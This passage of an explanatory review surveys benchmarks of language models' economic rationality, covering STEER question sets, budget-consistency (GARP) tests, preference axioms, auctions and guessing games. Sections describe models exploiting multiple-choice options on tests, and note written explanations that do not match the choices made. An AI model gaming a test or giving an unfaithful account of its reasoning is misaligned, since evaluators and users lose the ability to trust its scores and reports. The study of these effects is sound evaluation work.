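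GPT-4 Turbo scored lower on questions at higher grade levels. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.75 on the foundations, about 0.5 in grades 3 and 4, and almost 0 from grade 9 on. It scored −0.121 on best-response questions, which fix the opponent's move. With two options per question, that would be about 44% correct.

This result is odd because finding a best response only requires comparing a few numbers. The same model did well on questions about level-k reasoning, where a player has to think about how far ahead the others are thinking. The format may have caused the difficulty. Many of the questions from grade 9 up present a game as a table with two payoffs in each cell, and a model that reads the wrong payoff will choose badly even if its method for finding a best response is correct.

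GPT-4 Turbo did much better on some elements when it explained its reasoning. One was the certainty effect, a tendency to overvalue outcomes that are certain. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, however cautious they are. With explanations, GPT-4 Turbo's normalized accuracy rose from 0.079 to 0.508 on this element and from 0.390 to 0.865 on the matching element for losses.

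All the models improved when they explained their reasoning before answering, though not equally across elements. They also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples, but did worse again with four or more. Raman and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds on each model's ability. A score from a model that must answer immediately is a poor guide to how an agent would perform if it could think first.

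The dependency analysis also revealed a fault in the benchmark. Models did better at finding Nash equilibria than at a prerequisite skill, repeatedly deleting moves that are never worth playing against the moves that remain. In some games this procedure leaves only the equilibrium, so an equilibrium test with enough of these games should have been at least as hard as the prerequisite. Raman and colleagues concluded that their equilibrium questions did not represent these games adequately.

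### Risk neutrality as the right answer

The answer key is based on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are conditions on choices between gambles. Anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. The axioms don't fix the shape of that function, so they allow a person to prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, or the reverse. Where Raman and colleagues needed a single answer, they assumed that utility rises in proportion to money. An agent with this utility function is risk neutral, meaning it values a gamble only by its average payout, so it is indifferent between the two options.

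The assumption can change the answer. Suppose Job P in the earlier question paid $84,800. Job Q would still pay more on average ($85,000). But for someone whose utility is the logarithm of salary, a common way of modelling caution, Job Q is only as good as a guaranteed salary of about $84,400. This person should take Job P, and would choose the same way in every similar case.

The actual job question avoids this problem by telling the model to maximise expected salary, so a cautious person can answer it correctly without giving up their caution. A grade 4 question about two drugs is less clear. Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of worsening the health of 500. Drug Y has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 and a 50% chance of worsening the health of 1,000. The question asks only what to do based on this information. Drug X saves more patients on average (525 against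 500) and harms fewer (325 against 500), so it is better on average however one weighs the two outcomes. But someone who mainly wants a good chance of saving many patients could reasonably choose Drug Y.

Raman and colleagues chose risk neutrality because it is a simple reference point that readers can easily understand, and they do not claim it is always right. That is a fair defence for questions that state the goal, and for small sums, where most people have little reason to be cautious, but it is weaker for large stakes. Fire insurance premiums normally exceed the average payout, so a risk-neutral agent would normally refuse to insure a house, although many homeowners would want the agent to buy the insurance.

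The choice matters more if models have stable attitudes to risk. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* assumed a quadratic utility function, estimated risk aversion from models' choices between portfolios, and found that every model in its sample was risk averse. A risk-neutral answer key would count such a model's cautious choices between close gambles as errors. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes, however. Raman and colleagues found that its answers didn't consistently favour or avoid risk, but became more erratic when the question was about medical treatments. They suspected that its training had taught it to treat medicine as a sensitive subject.

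### STEER-ME and fresh questions

STEER mostly leaves out situations where many people trade and none of them can affect the price. For example, a small farm choosing between wheat and corn can take the market price as given, while a phone manufacturer has to consider how rivals will respond to its prices. STEER-ME covers these situations where no one can affect the price. Raman and colleagues divided them into 58 elements, including how much a consumer should buy, how much a firm should produce, which price balances supply and demand, and how much a tax costs society.

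They also changed how they made the questions, partly because of contamination. A model may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, in which case a high score might reflect memory. Their method, auto-STEER, can produce a new set on demand:

1. People write templates with blanks for the numbers.
2. A language model rewrites each template for up to ten domains, and people check and correct the results.
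3. The language model rewrites them again from different perspectives, such as "you" or "she", and then varies the wording and the objects.
4. A program fills the blanks with random numbers, calculates the correct answer and adds the options.

People checked 500 templates for each element and judged 99.88% valid. GPT-4o wrote most of the questions and was also one of the models tested, so Raman and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write new questions for three elements. Neither model did significantly better or worse on the new questions.

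New numbers prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer, but not from learning the pattern of the questions. Raman and colleagues also recommend auto-STEER as a source of training material. If developers used it that way, a later high score would partly reflect practice on this type of question. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Raman and colleagues stated that the method mitigates the risk of contamination. In the NeurIPS version later that year, they wrote only that the variety of questions "could help to reduce" it.

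The study covered 27 models. o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, came first on every element on which the researchers tested it. Because of the cost, they tested it on only 13 elements, compared with 35 for the other commercial models. No other model consistently beat the rest. There seem to be no published scores on either benchmark for the models of 2026, so these results are about models that developers have long since replaced.

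Some of the failures were due to weak arithmetic. Raman and colleagues compared questions that require exponents with versions that don't. Models that were relatively good at exponents lost less accuracy on the versions that required them, with a correlation of 0.77. A model that understands the economics can therefore score low on an economic element because it calculates poorly.

Others depended on the subject. One element asks whether a model recognises that a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, under the usual assumptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 66 percentage points lower when the question was about technology than when it was about ordinary consumer goods. In the technology versions, models often failed to recognise that they were dealing with a textbook economics problem. (Other studies find similar effects of wording in games.)

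### Near misses

Many wrong answers would have been correct for a different question. In one element, a person has to spread spending over time, which requires working out what future income is worth today. Suppose she will receive $100 in one year and $100 in two years, and each year of waiting reduces a payment's value by 1%. The first payment is worth $99 today and the second $98.01, for a total of $197.01. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often treated all the income as if it arrived after one year, which gives $198. It made this mistake in 36.2% of its wrong answers on the element.

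Another element tests whether models can find the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction. Models often solved a more familiar problem instead, finding the most satisfaction a given budget could buy. This mistake accounted for about half the wrong answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 23% and 15% of those from the smaller GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

Raman and colleagues suggest that more capable models engage better with the economics even when their answers are wrong. But they could tell that a model had solved the wrong problem only if it solved that problem correctly. They would have missed cases where a small model chose the wrong problem and also made an arithmetic error, so the true difference between models may be smaller.

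The models also struggled to calculate the loss caused by a monopoly. Suppose a firm can make a product for $2 a unit, and it can sell Q units at a price of 10 − Q dollars. It earns most by selling 4 units at $6, while competition would bring the price down to $2 and sales up to 8. The loss is the value to buyers of the 4 unsold units, minus the cost of making them. On a graph of price against quantity, this is a triangle with an area of ½ × $4 × 4 = $8. Of the commercial models, only o1-preview calculated such losses reliably. Nearly 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses used the same wrong formula.

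Near misses are a practical problem because they look plausible, and a customer who needs the model's help is unlikely to notice that $198 should have been $197.01.

### Working back from the options

When a question lists possible answers, a model can test each one instead of solving the problem. In one question, John makes leather wallets and has to decide how much to invest in additional capital. The options are 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09. A student would normally use calculus, but calculating the profit for each option is enough. The profits are about 7.10, 7.01, 6.64 and 6.97, so 0.44 is correct because it gives the highest profit.

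GPT-4o used this method on the wallet question. Raman and colleagues also found it in every correct answer they spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this element. On the wallet question, GPT-4o wrote out the formula for each option's profit but not the four results, then gave 0.44 as the most profitable option. Its written explanation therefore doesn't show how, or whether, it compared the profits.

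To measure how much the answer options helped, the researchers had models reason about the question before seeing the options. GPT-4o's accuracy on profit maximisation fell from 33.2% to 27.1%, about two percentage points above guessing. When models had to give their own number, none got more than 10% right. Models did better when they were shown options after reasoning partly because they chose the option closest to a wrong answer, which was sometimes the correct one.

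Answer options can also reveal a mistake. One question involved 820 city shoppers and 384 suburban shoppers, each wanting a certain amount of bedding at a given price. Without the options, GPT-4o added the demand of one city shopper to that of one suburban shopper and got about 8 units. When the options were shown, all in the thousands, it multiplied by the number of shoppers and got the correct total, about 5,412.

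A further test replaced one option with "No other option is correct". This option was right rarely enough that always choosing it would do no better than guessing. Across 20 elements, o1-preview chose it in 78% of the cases where it was right, and Claude 3 Haiku in only 5%. On profit maximisation, o1-preview's accuracy still fell by 15.1% when none of the listed numbers was correct, so its high score on that element may also depend partly on the options. The researchers could not check this with free answers, because they had no access to its reasoning.

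Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, studied the problem across 15 benchmarks, including STEER-ME, and 27 models, including OpenAI's o3. They define exploitation as the accuracy that a model gains from the options beyond what guessing would explain. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without options. If it guessed on the other 60% when given four options, it would get a quarter of those right, for a total of 55%. If it actually gets 67%, its exploitation is 12 points. In general, with k options:

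exploitation = accuracy with options − [accuracy without options + (1 − accuracy without options) / k]

They found that large models did much better on multiple-choice questions than on free-answer ones when they could reason after seeing the options. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce this advantage. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance if models did all their reasoning before the options appeared. But this is difficult to arrange with reasoning models, which reason again as soon as they receive the options. Multiple choice is therefore less suitable for later models than it was for GPT-4 Turbo, where it worked reasonably well.

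### From answers to actions

Working back from the options is a problem for a model in some tasks but not others. An agent choosing between four flights should compare them one by one, but an agent setting a price has to come up with the number itself. Raman and colleagues cite a study of chatbot conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions, so the second case is probably more typical.

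A correct free answer is better evidence, but the question still supplies much of the information needed to reach it. The job question gives the salaries, the chance of a bonus and the goal. A real adviser would have to find out whether the company usually pays its bonuses and whether the customer could afford a year without one. An agent managing a software project would receive invoices and sales forecasts over several months, and nobody would tell it when to consider abandoning the project. It might correctly answer a question about why sunk costs are irrelevant, yet fail to identify one in the project.

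A model may also identify the right move without making it. Asking a model for a Nash equilibrium tests whether it can find one, but not whether it would play it against an opponent who may deviate. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* combines questionnaires with games partly to compare theoretical with practical rationality, and other studies have found gaps between what models can state about a game and how they play it.

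Small error rates add up over a series of decisions. If an agent makes each decision correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of making ten decisions without a mistake. A benchmark that scores questions separately doesn't show whether the agent would notice an early mistake and correct it.

Wrong answers are also limited evidence of how a model will act. GPT-4 Turbo failed many questions that it could answer once it was allowed to explain its reasoning, and an agent with a spreadsheet might avoid most of the arithmetic errors in STEER-ME. A wrong answer is most informative when the model had time to reason, a calculator and a clearly stated goal. If it still solves the wrong problem, we have little reason to expect it to do better when it must identify the problem itself.

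## Budget choices and tests of preference axioms

Examiners without an answer key can still check whether a model's choices fit together. Chen and colleagues were the first to do this with budgets. In their 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5, the model had 100 points to divide between two goods in each decision, and the prices changed every time. They used four pairs of goods:

- Risk: two accounts, only one of which would pay out.
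- Time: money today and money in a month.
- Social: money for the model and money for a stranger.
- Food: meat and tomatoes.

They collected 100 sets of 25 decisions for each pair, 10,000 decisions in all, and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States. The table shows the average CCEIs, where 1 means full consistency.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, 11 listed options |
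|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 357 of the 400 sets and had a higher average than people in every domain. The budgets made the test demanding enough, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), detailed data on individual people almost always contain some violations.

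Restating the same prices as points per unit made both people and GPT-3.5 less consistent, but the drop was smaller for people. GPT-3.5 also became much less responsive to prices. If a buyer always takes relatively less of a good as it becomes relatively more expensive, the correlation between relative price and relative quantity is −1. GPT-3.5's average correlations had all been between −0.95 and −1 before the change, but afterward they were −0.05 for risk, −0.12 for time and −0.50 for food. In the social task the correlation was +0.27, so it tended to buy more for whichever person was more expensive to pay.

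Chen and colleagues suggest that the model defaulted to an even split because texts about dividing things often mention one. But an agent that always spends half its budget on each good is perfectly consistent, so this can't fully explain the model's inconsistent choices. The model probably switched between rules or misread some prices.

### Simple rules that score 1

Chen and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the choices in each domain. One parameter is the weight on one good against the other, and another describes how readily the buyer switches to whichever good is cheaper. For GPT-3.5, both were close to one half in every domain, with weights from 0.501 to 0.512 and switching parameters from 0.466 to 0.520. People varied much more between domains. They gave their own money a weight of 0.735 against a stranger's, for example, while GPT-3.5 treated its own money and a stranger's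 almost exactly as it treated meat and tomatoes.

When both numbers are one half, the best choice is simply to divide the points in the same ratio as the exchange rates. If a point buys 3 units of A or 1 unit of B, 75 points go to A and 25 to B. A model could follow this rule without considering what the goods are. Chen and colleagues did not investigate how GPT-3.5 made its choices, so it is unclear whether the model did this.

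Other simple rules also satisfy GARP at any prices. The table shows four of them applied to a risk task in which a coin flip decides which account pays, with the same exchange rates.

| Rule | Points in A and B | Payout if A pays | Payout if B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each account | 50, 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Same ratio as the exchange rates | 75, 25 | 225 | 25 |
| Everything at the better rate | 100, 0 | 300 | 0 |
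| Same payout either way | 25, 75 | 75 | 75 |

All four rules have a CCEI of 1, but one guarantees a payout of 75 and another stakes everything on a chance of 300. A customer would care a great deal which rule an agent followed. Checking that the agent buys less of a good when its price rises doesn't fully distinguish the rules, because the first two both give a correlation of exactly −1.

### Larger and smaller models in 2025

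*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* repeated the risk and social tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the standard version, each model made its 25 decisions one at a time, with its earlier answers visible. In one variation it received all 25 tasks in a single prompt, and in another it chose from 21 listed options for each decision.

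| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, one at a time | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| Risk, all in one prompt | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| Risk, listed options | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.902 |
| Social, one at a time | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Social, all in one prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| Social, listed options | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.916 |

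In comparable experiments, average human scores ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. Whether Llama does better or worse than people therefore depends on the human sample. Its 0.953 for risk is well within the human range but significantly below the human score in the 2023 experiment.

The researchers also simulated 100 random choosers, who on average scored significantly lower than all four models did when the models answered one question at a time. This shows that the budgets were hard enough for the scores to be meaningful. But a model that weighs risk against reward and one that follows a fixed rule would both beat random choice, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

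Putting all the tasks in one prompt does not change the budgets, so the drops for Llama and Qwen are failures of consistency in a practical sense. The researchers suspect that answering everything at once leaves less room for step-by-step reasoning. Neither variation made much difference for the two larger models, which suggests that GPT-3.5's trouble with listed options was a limitation of that model rather than of language models in general.

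Assigning the models a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation had no significant effect on any of their scores. In separate games about sharing money and taking risks, such roles significantly changed the models' decisions in 35.7% of the comparisons. So a role can change what a model chooses while leaving it just as consistent. However, Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that telling a model it was a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

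### Moral questions with a budget

Moral opinions don't have prices, so Seror had to create trade-offs between them. He gave 39 models five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone emotional harm. The models rated their agreement with each from 0 to 5 by choosing one of 100 listed sets of ratings. In one round, for example, twice the first rating plus the other four had to equal 12. The ratings 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 would qualify, but raising the first would mean lowering others. Other rounds counted some ratings down from 5 instead of up from 0, so that the trade-offs ran in different directions.

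Seven of the 39 models beat 95% of random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have done so by luck. This is some evidence of consistency in the group, but one or two of the seven may have been lucky. The seven included a Llama model with only about a billion parameters, while most of the larger models did not reach the 95% threshold.

Some of the failures occurred because several models picked "Option 1" in every round. Since the lists were random, this amounts to choosing at random. One Mistral model described its answer as "just a random selection". Other failures may be due to the design, since 100 randomly drawn options can leave out the one that a consistent model would have chosen. For this reason, Seror compared the models with random choosers instead of requiring a perfect score.

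The seven models that passed had mostly moderate estimated ideal ratings, ranging from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. A model that always chose the least extreme set of ratings would produce a similar pattern, and its choices might not depend on the moral questions at all.

### Reasoning and induced emotions

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which also underlie STEER's answer key:

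- Completeness requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. The researchers asked each question twice with the options in a different order, and counted a changed answer as a violation.
- Transitivity rules out cycles. Some of the questions asked a model to compare a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death and a silence that leads to a death, two at a time.
- Continuity requires a point at which a mixture of a better and a worse outcome is as good as one in between. The researchers offered $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked that the model switched to the gamble only once.
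- Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into two options shouldn't reverse a preference between them. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should still prefer the $30 if each option carries the same 33% chance of paying $10 instead.

Across model families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues concluded that non-reasoning models often fail to meet even basic rationality requirements, and that using them in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

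But Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain in the tests of continuity and independence, so these questions have correct answers. In the continuity example, the gamble is worth more than $20 on average exactly when the chance of $30 is above 50%. A model could therefore violate the axiom by miscalculating. Reasoning helps with calculation, so part of its advantage may come from better arithmetic. Tak and colleagues say they needed the instruction because the test only works if the model ranks the outcomes in a known order. They did not always state a goal in the tests of completeness and transitivity.

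*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* seems to contradict Tak and colleagues' conclusion. It tested twelve non-reasoning models in June 2026 on choices between investment portfolios, and found that transitivity held perfectly or almost perfectly. The models' task was easier in one respect, because every option was just an expected return and a measure of risk, with no moral questions. Tak and colleagues counted a change of answer after the options were reordered as a failure of completeness, while the portfolio study measured the effect of position separately. Position was one of the models' two weakest results there too.

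The portfolio study's other weak result concerned irrelevant options. Suppose a model chooses portfolio A 60% of the time and portfolio B 40% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The researchers then add a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either. If the odds of A against B rise to 3 to 1, the model still ranks A above B and passes a test of transitivity, but the strength of its preference has doubled because of an option that should not have affected it. The study's index for this is 2 / (1 + r), where r is the factor by which the odds changed, so the model would score 2/3. Such shifts change the model's favourite only when it was nearly indifferent before.

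Tak and colleagues also induced emotions, either by asking a model to pretend to feel them or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion to its internal activity. Both methods modestly lowered compliance with the axioms, and stronger emotions lowered it more. The choices themselves could change much more. When asked to pretend to be afraid, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, almost never gambled, whatever the odds. An agent that always refuses to gamble can satisfy the axioms, so a model's score may drop only slightly even when its behaviour changes completely.

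The models' written reasoning doesn't always match these choices. When the researchers offered the slightly larger Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, with no emotion induced, it wrote at length that it couldn't really receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Consistency as a training signal

Andrews, who recommends GARP tests for evaluating models without an answer key, also proposes using them to train models. Training would adjust a model to reduce a penalty equal to 1 minus the CCEI of its answers to generated budget problems. The CCEI suits this purpose better than a pass-or-fail GARP result because it can rise when a model's answers become more consistent but still violate GARP.

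He suggests a similar penalty for beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. These add up to 110%, so someone could bet 50 cents against each at the model's odds and make 5 cents whether or not it rains. The penalty is the largest profit an opponent could guarantee for each dollar staked, here 5 cents. A third penalty tests whether a model's portfolio choices could come from a single set of beliefs and a single utility function. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model.

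Andrews reports no experiment on the proposal, so it isn't known whether the penalties would work or what else they would change. The closest results Andrews cites are for related methods. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a sequence-prediction model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP, and it became substantially better at predicting what consumers chose. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to forecast events, and its forecasts became more consistent with each other although the training rewarded only accuracy.

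Common training methods already involve a form of consistency. Developers often train a separate reward model on people's comparisons between answers, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that the usual reward model satisfies a stricter condition than GARP. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. This condition applies to the reward model, so the language model may still choose inconsistently.

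If developers trained a model only with a penalty on inconsistency, the model could avoid the penalty by learning one of the fixed rules above. Andrews accepts that consistent choices can serve terrible goals and recommends such penalties only alongside other training signals.

The portfolio study took a more direct approach by training an open model to have a particular attitude to risk. The study valued each portfolio as its expected return minus β times a measure of risk (the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the return), so a higher β means more caution. Given a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 20%, an agent should choose the riskier one if its β is below about 1.67. After training, the model's choices closely matched the values of β that the researchers had set. Unlike a penalty on inconsistency,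 this approach requires someone to decide in advance how cautious the agent should be.

### Is a prompt a budget?

Unlike a shopper, a model can overspend its budget, for example by allocating 120 points when it has only 100. In the 2025 budget experiment, the researchers enforced the limit only by discarding such answers and asking again until they had 25 valid ones. The models rarely broke the limit. In the standard version, only Llama gave any invalid answers, and only in one of its 100 sets of risk choices.

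A harder problem is that inferring preferences from choices assumes that more is better, and it's unclear in what sense more meat or more points are better for a model. Rawat notes that the classical theory is about a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while these experiments treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase. He regards the results as useful diagnostics of a trained system, but not as evidence that it has a stable utility function of the kind economists use to judge welfare.

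Researchers also have to decide which parts of the prompt belong to the budget. If only the prices and the points count, GPT-3.5 faced the same budgets when Chen and colleagues restated the prices, and it should have made the same choices. If the whole text counts, the two versions were different situations, so different choices were not inconsistent. Under the second interpretation, almost no choices could be called inconsistent, because no two prompts in an experiment are identical. The first is more useful to a customer, who would not expect an agent's purchases to depend on whether a shop lists prices in dollars per kilogram or kilograms per dollar.

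The 2025 paper accepts that nobody can pay a model, but recommends describing the usual payment rule anyway to keep the experiments comparable with human ones. Omitting the rule made no substantial difference to the scores. The paper argues that payment is there to stop people from misreporting their preferences, which models have less reason to do. This is a fair reply to the worry about misreporting, but it assumes that the model has preferences to report.

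Seror's reply avoids that assumption. His test only checks whether some set of preferences could explain the answers, and he accepts that the models may be imitating moral discussions in their training data. A consistent imitation could still influence the advice that people receive. He adds that surveys of people also don't show whether respondents would act on their stated views.

The portfolio study argues mathematically that a language model's internal scores can stand in for utilities. The formula that turns these scores into probabilities is the same one that economists use for people whose utility includes a random element. But the formula also applies when a model completes a nursery rhyme, so the equivalence alone doesn't make the scores preferences. The study uses the axioms as a separate test of whether the scores behave like preferences, and the effects of position and irrelevant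 options suggest that they don't always do so.

### Preferences across conversations

A model that can see its earlier answers may be consistent because it is copying them. An agent that shops for thousands of customers starts a new conversation each time, and a consistency score from one conversation doesn't show whether the agent's preferences stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Suppose an agent has $12 and always spends all of it on tea in one conversation and all of it on coffee in another. Each conversation on its own has a CCEI of 1. But in the first, the agent buys six packets of tea at $2 each when six packets of coffee would have cost $6. In the second, the prices are reversed, and it buys six packets of coffee for $12 when six packets of tea would have cost $6. Pooling the two conversations gives a CCEI of 0.5.

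The budget experiments averaged the scores of 100 separate conversations, which would hide this problem. It would be better to ask each budget question in a separate conversation and calculate one score from all the answers. The portfolio study came close to this by putting each comparison in a separate prompt, so its good results on transitivity are better evidence of stable preferences than a high CCEI from a single conversation.

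In the 2025 study's games, GPT-4o gave a stranger exactly half of its $100 in each of 100 runs. Llama's decisions across five tasks varied almost as much from run to run as decisions vary between people, with a standardised spread of 0.218, against 0.231 for people. So Llama can be fairly consistent within one conversation and still make different choices in the next.

Preferences may also depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. All twelve non-reasoning models in the portfolio study were risk averse. When Tak and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason, it chose between gambles and sure sums almost entirely by their average payout, with little sign of risk aversion. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a customer who turns on an agent's reasoning mode to reduce mistakes may also get an agent that takes more risks with their money.

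## Auctions, guessing games and other games of single moves

In a game, unlike in a budget task, the result depends on other players' choices. A player has to predict those choices, and a wrong prediction can ruin a move even if the rest of the reasoning is sound. EconArena tests this ability with two games in which all players simultaneously choose one number each. Guo and colleagues put each game into a single prompt, so the result doesn't depend on how well a model handles a long conversation.

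In the guessing game, each player picks a number between 0 and, say, 100. The player closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize, and ties share it. Economists call this a beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces that other readers would pick. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so a guess above that makes no sense. If everyone sees this, the target can't exceed 44.4, and the same reasoning continues down to 0. If players can pick any number in the range, the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. If they can pick only whole numbers, five players who all guess 1 are also in equilibrium, because a player who switched to 0 would lower the target to 0.53, which is closer to 1, and so would lose.

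In the auction, each bidder learns privately what the item is worth to them and submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $60 to Nina. If the highest rival bid is $50, she gains $10 by bidding $60 and nothing by bidding $45. If the highest rival bid is $70, bidding $80 would win her the item at a loss of $10. Bidding exactly $60 is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid ever does better, though others often do just as well.

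Guo and colleagues go further and wrongly describe truthful bidding as the auction's only pure equilibrium, meaning the only one in which nobody chooses at random. Suppose Nina values the item at $60 and the only other bidder, Omar, values it at $40. If Omar bids $100 and Nina bids $0, Omar gets the item for nothing, and Nina could outbid him only by paying $100. Neither can gain by changing their bid, so this is also an equilibrium, although the item goes to the person who values it less. These bids are still an equilibrium when the bidders don't know each other's values, as long as Omar bids more than the item could be worth to Nina.

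Truthful bidding is still a good standard for a bidder who knows nothing about the others, because it is a dominant strategy and not just an equilibrium one. But a score based on distance from truthful bidding would count Nina's bid of $0 as a serious mistake, even though it is a best response to Omar's bid.

### When the equilibrium guess loses

The guessing game has a bigger problem of this kind, which Guo and colleagues illustrate themselves. Suppose the range is 0 to 10, four players guess 10, and the fifth guesses 0. The average is 8 and the target is 5.33. The guesses of 10 are 4.67 away and the guess of 0 is 5.33 away, so the only player at the equilibrium loses. Any whole number from 1 to 9 would have won. A guess of 1, for example, would have moved the target to 5.47, which is 4.47 from 1 and 4.53 from 10.

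Distance from equilibrium therefore measures a model's mistakes only if its opponents play the equilibrium. When the models played each other, the researchers scored them mainly by average payoff. They measured distance from equilibrium in games against four programmed rational players, which always made the equilibrium move. Any guess above 0 is a mistake in these games because it loses to the four guesses of 0.

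For the auction, the researchers measured how far each model's payoff was from the equilibrium payoff, and most models came very close. This is weaker evidence of truthful bidding than it seems. If Nina bids $90 for an item worth $60 to her, her payoff is the same as with a truthful bid unless the highest rival bid falls between $60 and $90. A bidder could therefore overbid every time and rarely lose money by doing so.

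### Results from nine models of 2023

None of the nine models consistently made the equilibrium guess against the programmed players. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest, with GPT-3.5 slightly behind. When GPT-4 explained its reasoning before answering, its average distance from that guess fell almost to 0. But when the models played each other, GPT-3.5 earned the most. The table shows average payoffs from another run with five of the stronger models.

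| | Guessing game, 100 sessions | Auction, 20 sessions | Auction, 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Claude 2 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Claude Instant | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The payoffs in the guessing game add up to 1, so each is a share of the prize. GPT-4 won less than the 0.20 it would have received from an even split, probably because it guessed too low against these opponents. Guo and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 chose strategies better when its opponents might not be rational. But GPT-3.5 may have guessed fairly high for no particular reason, which happened to work against these opponents. In the auction, the models ranked differently over 100 sessions than over 20, which suggests that much of the difference between the top four was noise.

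In theory, changing the range of numbers should make no difference, since the equilibrium guess is 0 whatever the upper limit. When the limit rose from below 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000, Claude 2's average payoff rose and GPT-3.5's fell. But the players shared a fixed prize, so a model's payoff could change because the others guessed differently.

The researchers also ran the auction at three scales. In the smallest version, values averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and each bidder had a budget of 100. The other two versions multiplied all three numbers by ten and by a hundred. This changed only the units, so every bid should have grown in proportion. But almost all the models earned nothing or lost money in the middle version, while several did well in the largest. Guo and colleagues suggest that higher values encouraged aggressive bidding and greater uncertainty encouraged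 caution, but neither the values nor the uncertainty had changed relative to the budget.

Showing the models up to three earlier rounds had opposite effects in the two games. Against the programmed players, most models' guesses moved closer to 0. GPT-3.5 and Baichuan2 moved fastest, and GPT-4 stayed closest overall. In the auction, every model that finished moved further from the equilibrium, and the models tended to overbid. This may be because they imitated what they saw. Copying earlier winners gives the right answer in the guessing game, but the right bid in an auction depends on the bidder's own value, not past prices.

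Some models broke the rules too often to get a score. Llama 2 broke them in 84% of guessing games and 81% of auctions, while GPT-4 never did. Guo and colleagues attribute the violations to complicated prompts, but in their own results, every model that had broken the auction rules did so less often after the history was added, even though this made the prompts longer. With prompts in Chinese, Claude 2 did much worse in the guessing game, while Llama 2 and ChatGLM2 were able to finish it, which they had failed to do in English.

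### Overrating human opponents

GPT-4's low guesses in 2023 cost it money against other models. Later models also seem to guess too low against people. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*) repeated classic guessing-game experiments with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against the groups that had taken part in the original experiments, such as students or the audience of an academic conference.

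The models adjusted their guesses to the opponents, but they consistently played in a more sophisticated way than the original participants had. In a summary of the research, HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, this appears as playing "too smart" and losing. The human results show how this can happen. In one of the original experiments, groups of 18 students guessed 29 on average, and groups of 18 professionals guessed 19. If the target is two-thirds of the average, someone joining 17 such students should guess about 19, and someone joining 17 such professionals about 12. A guess near 0 would be well off in both cases. (The models faced only these past results, not live players.)

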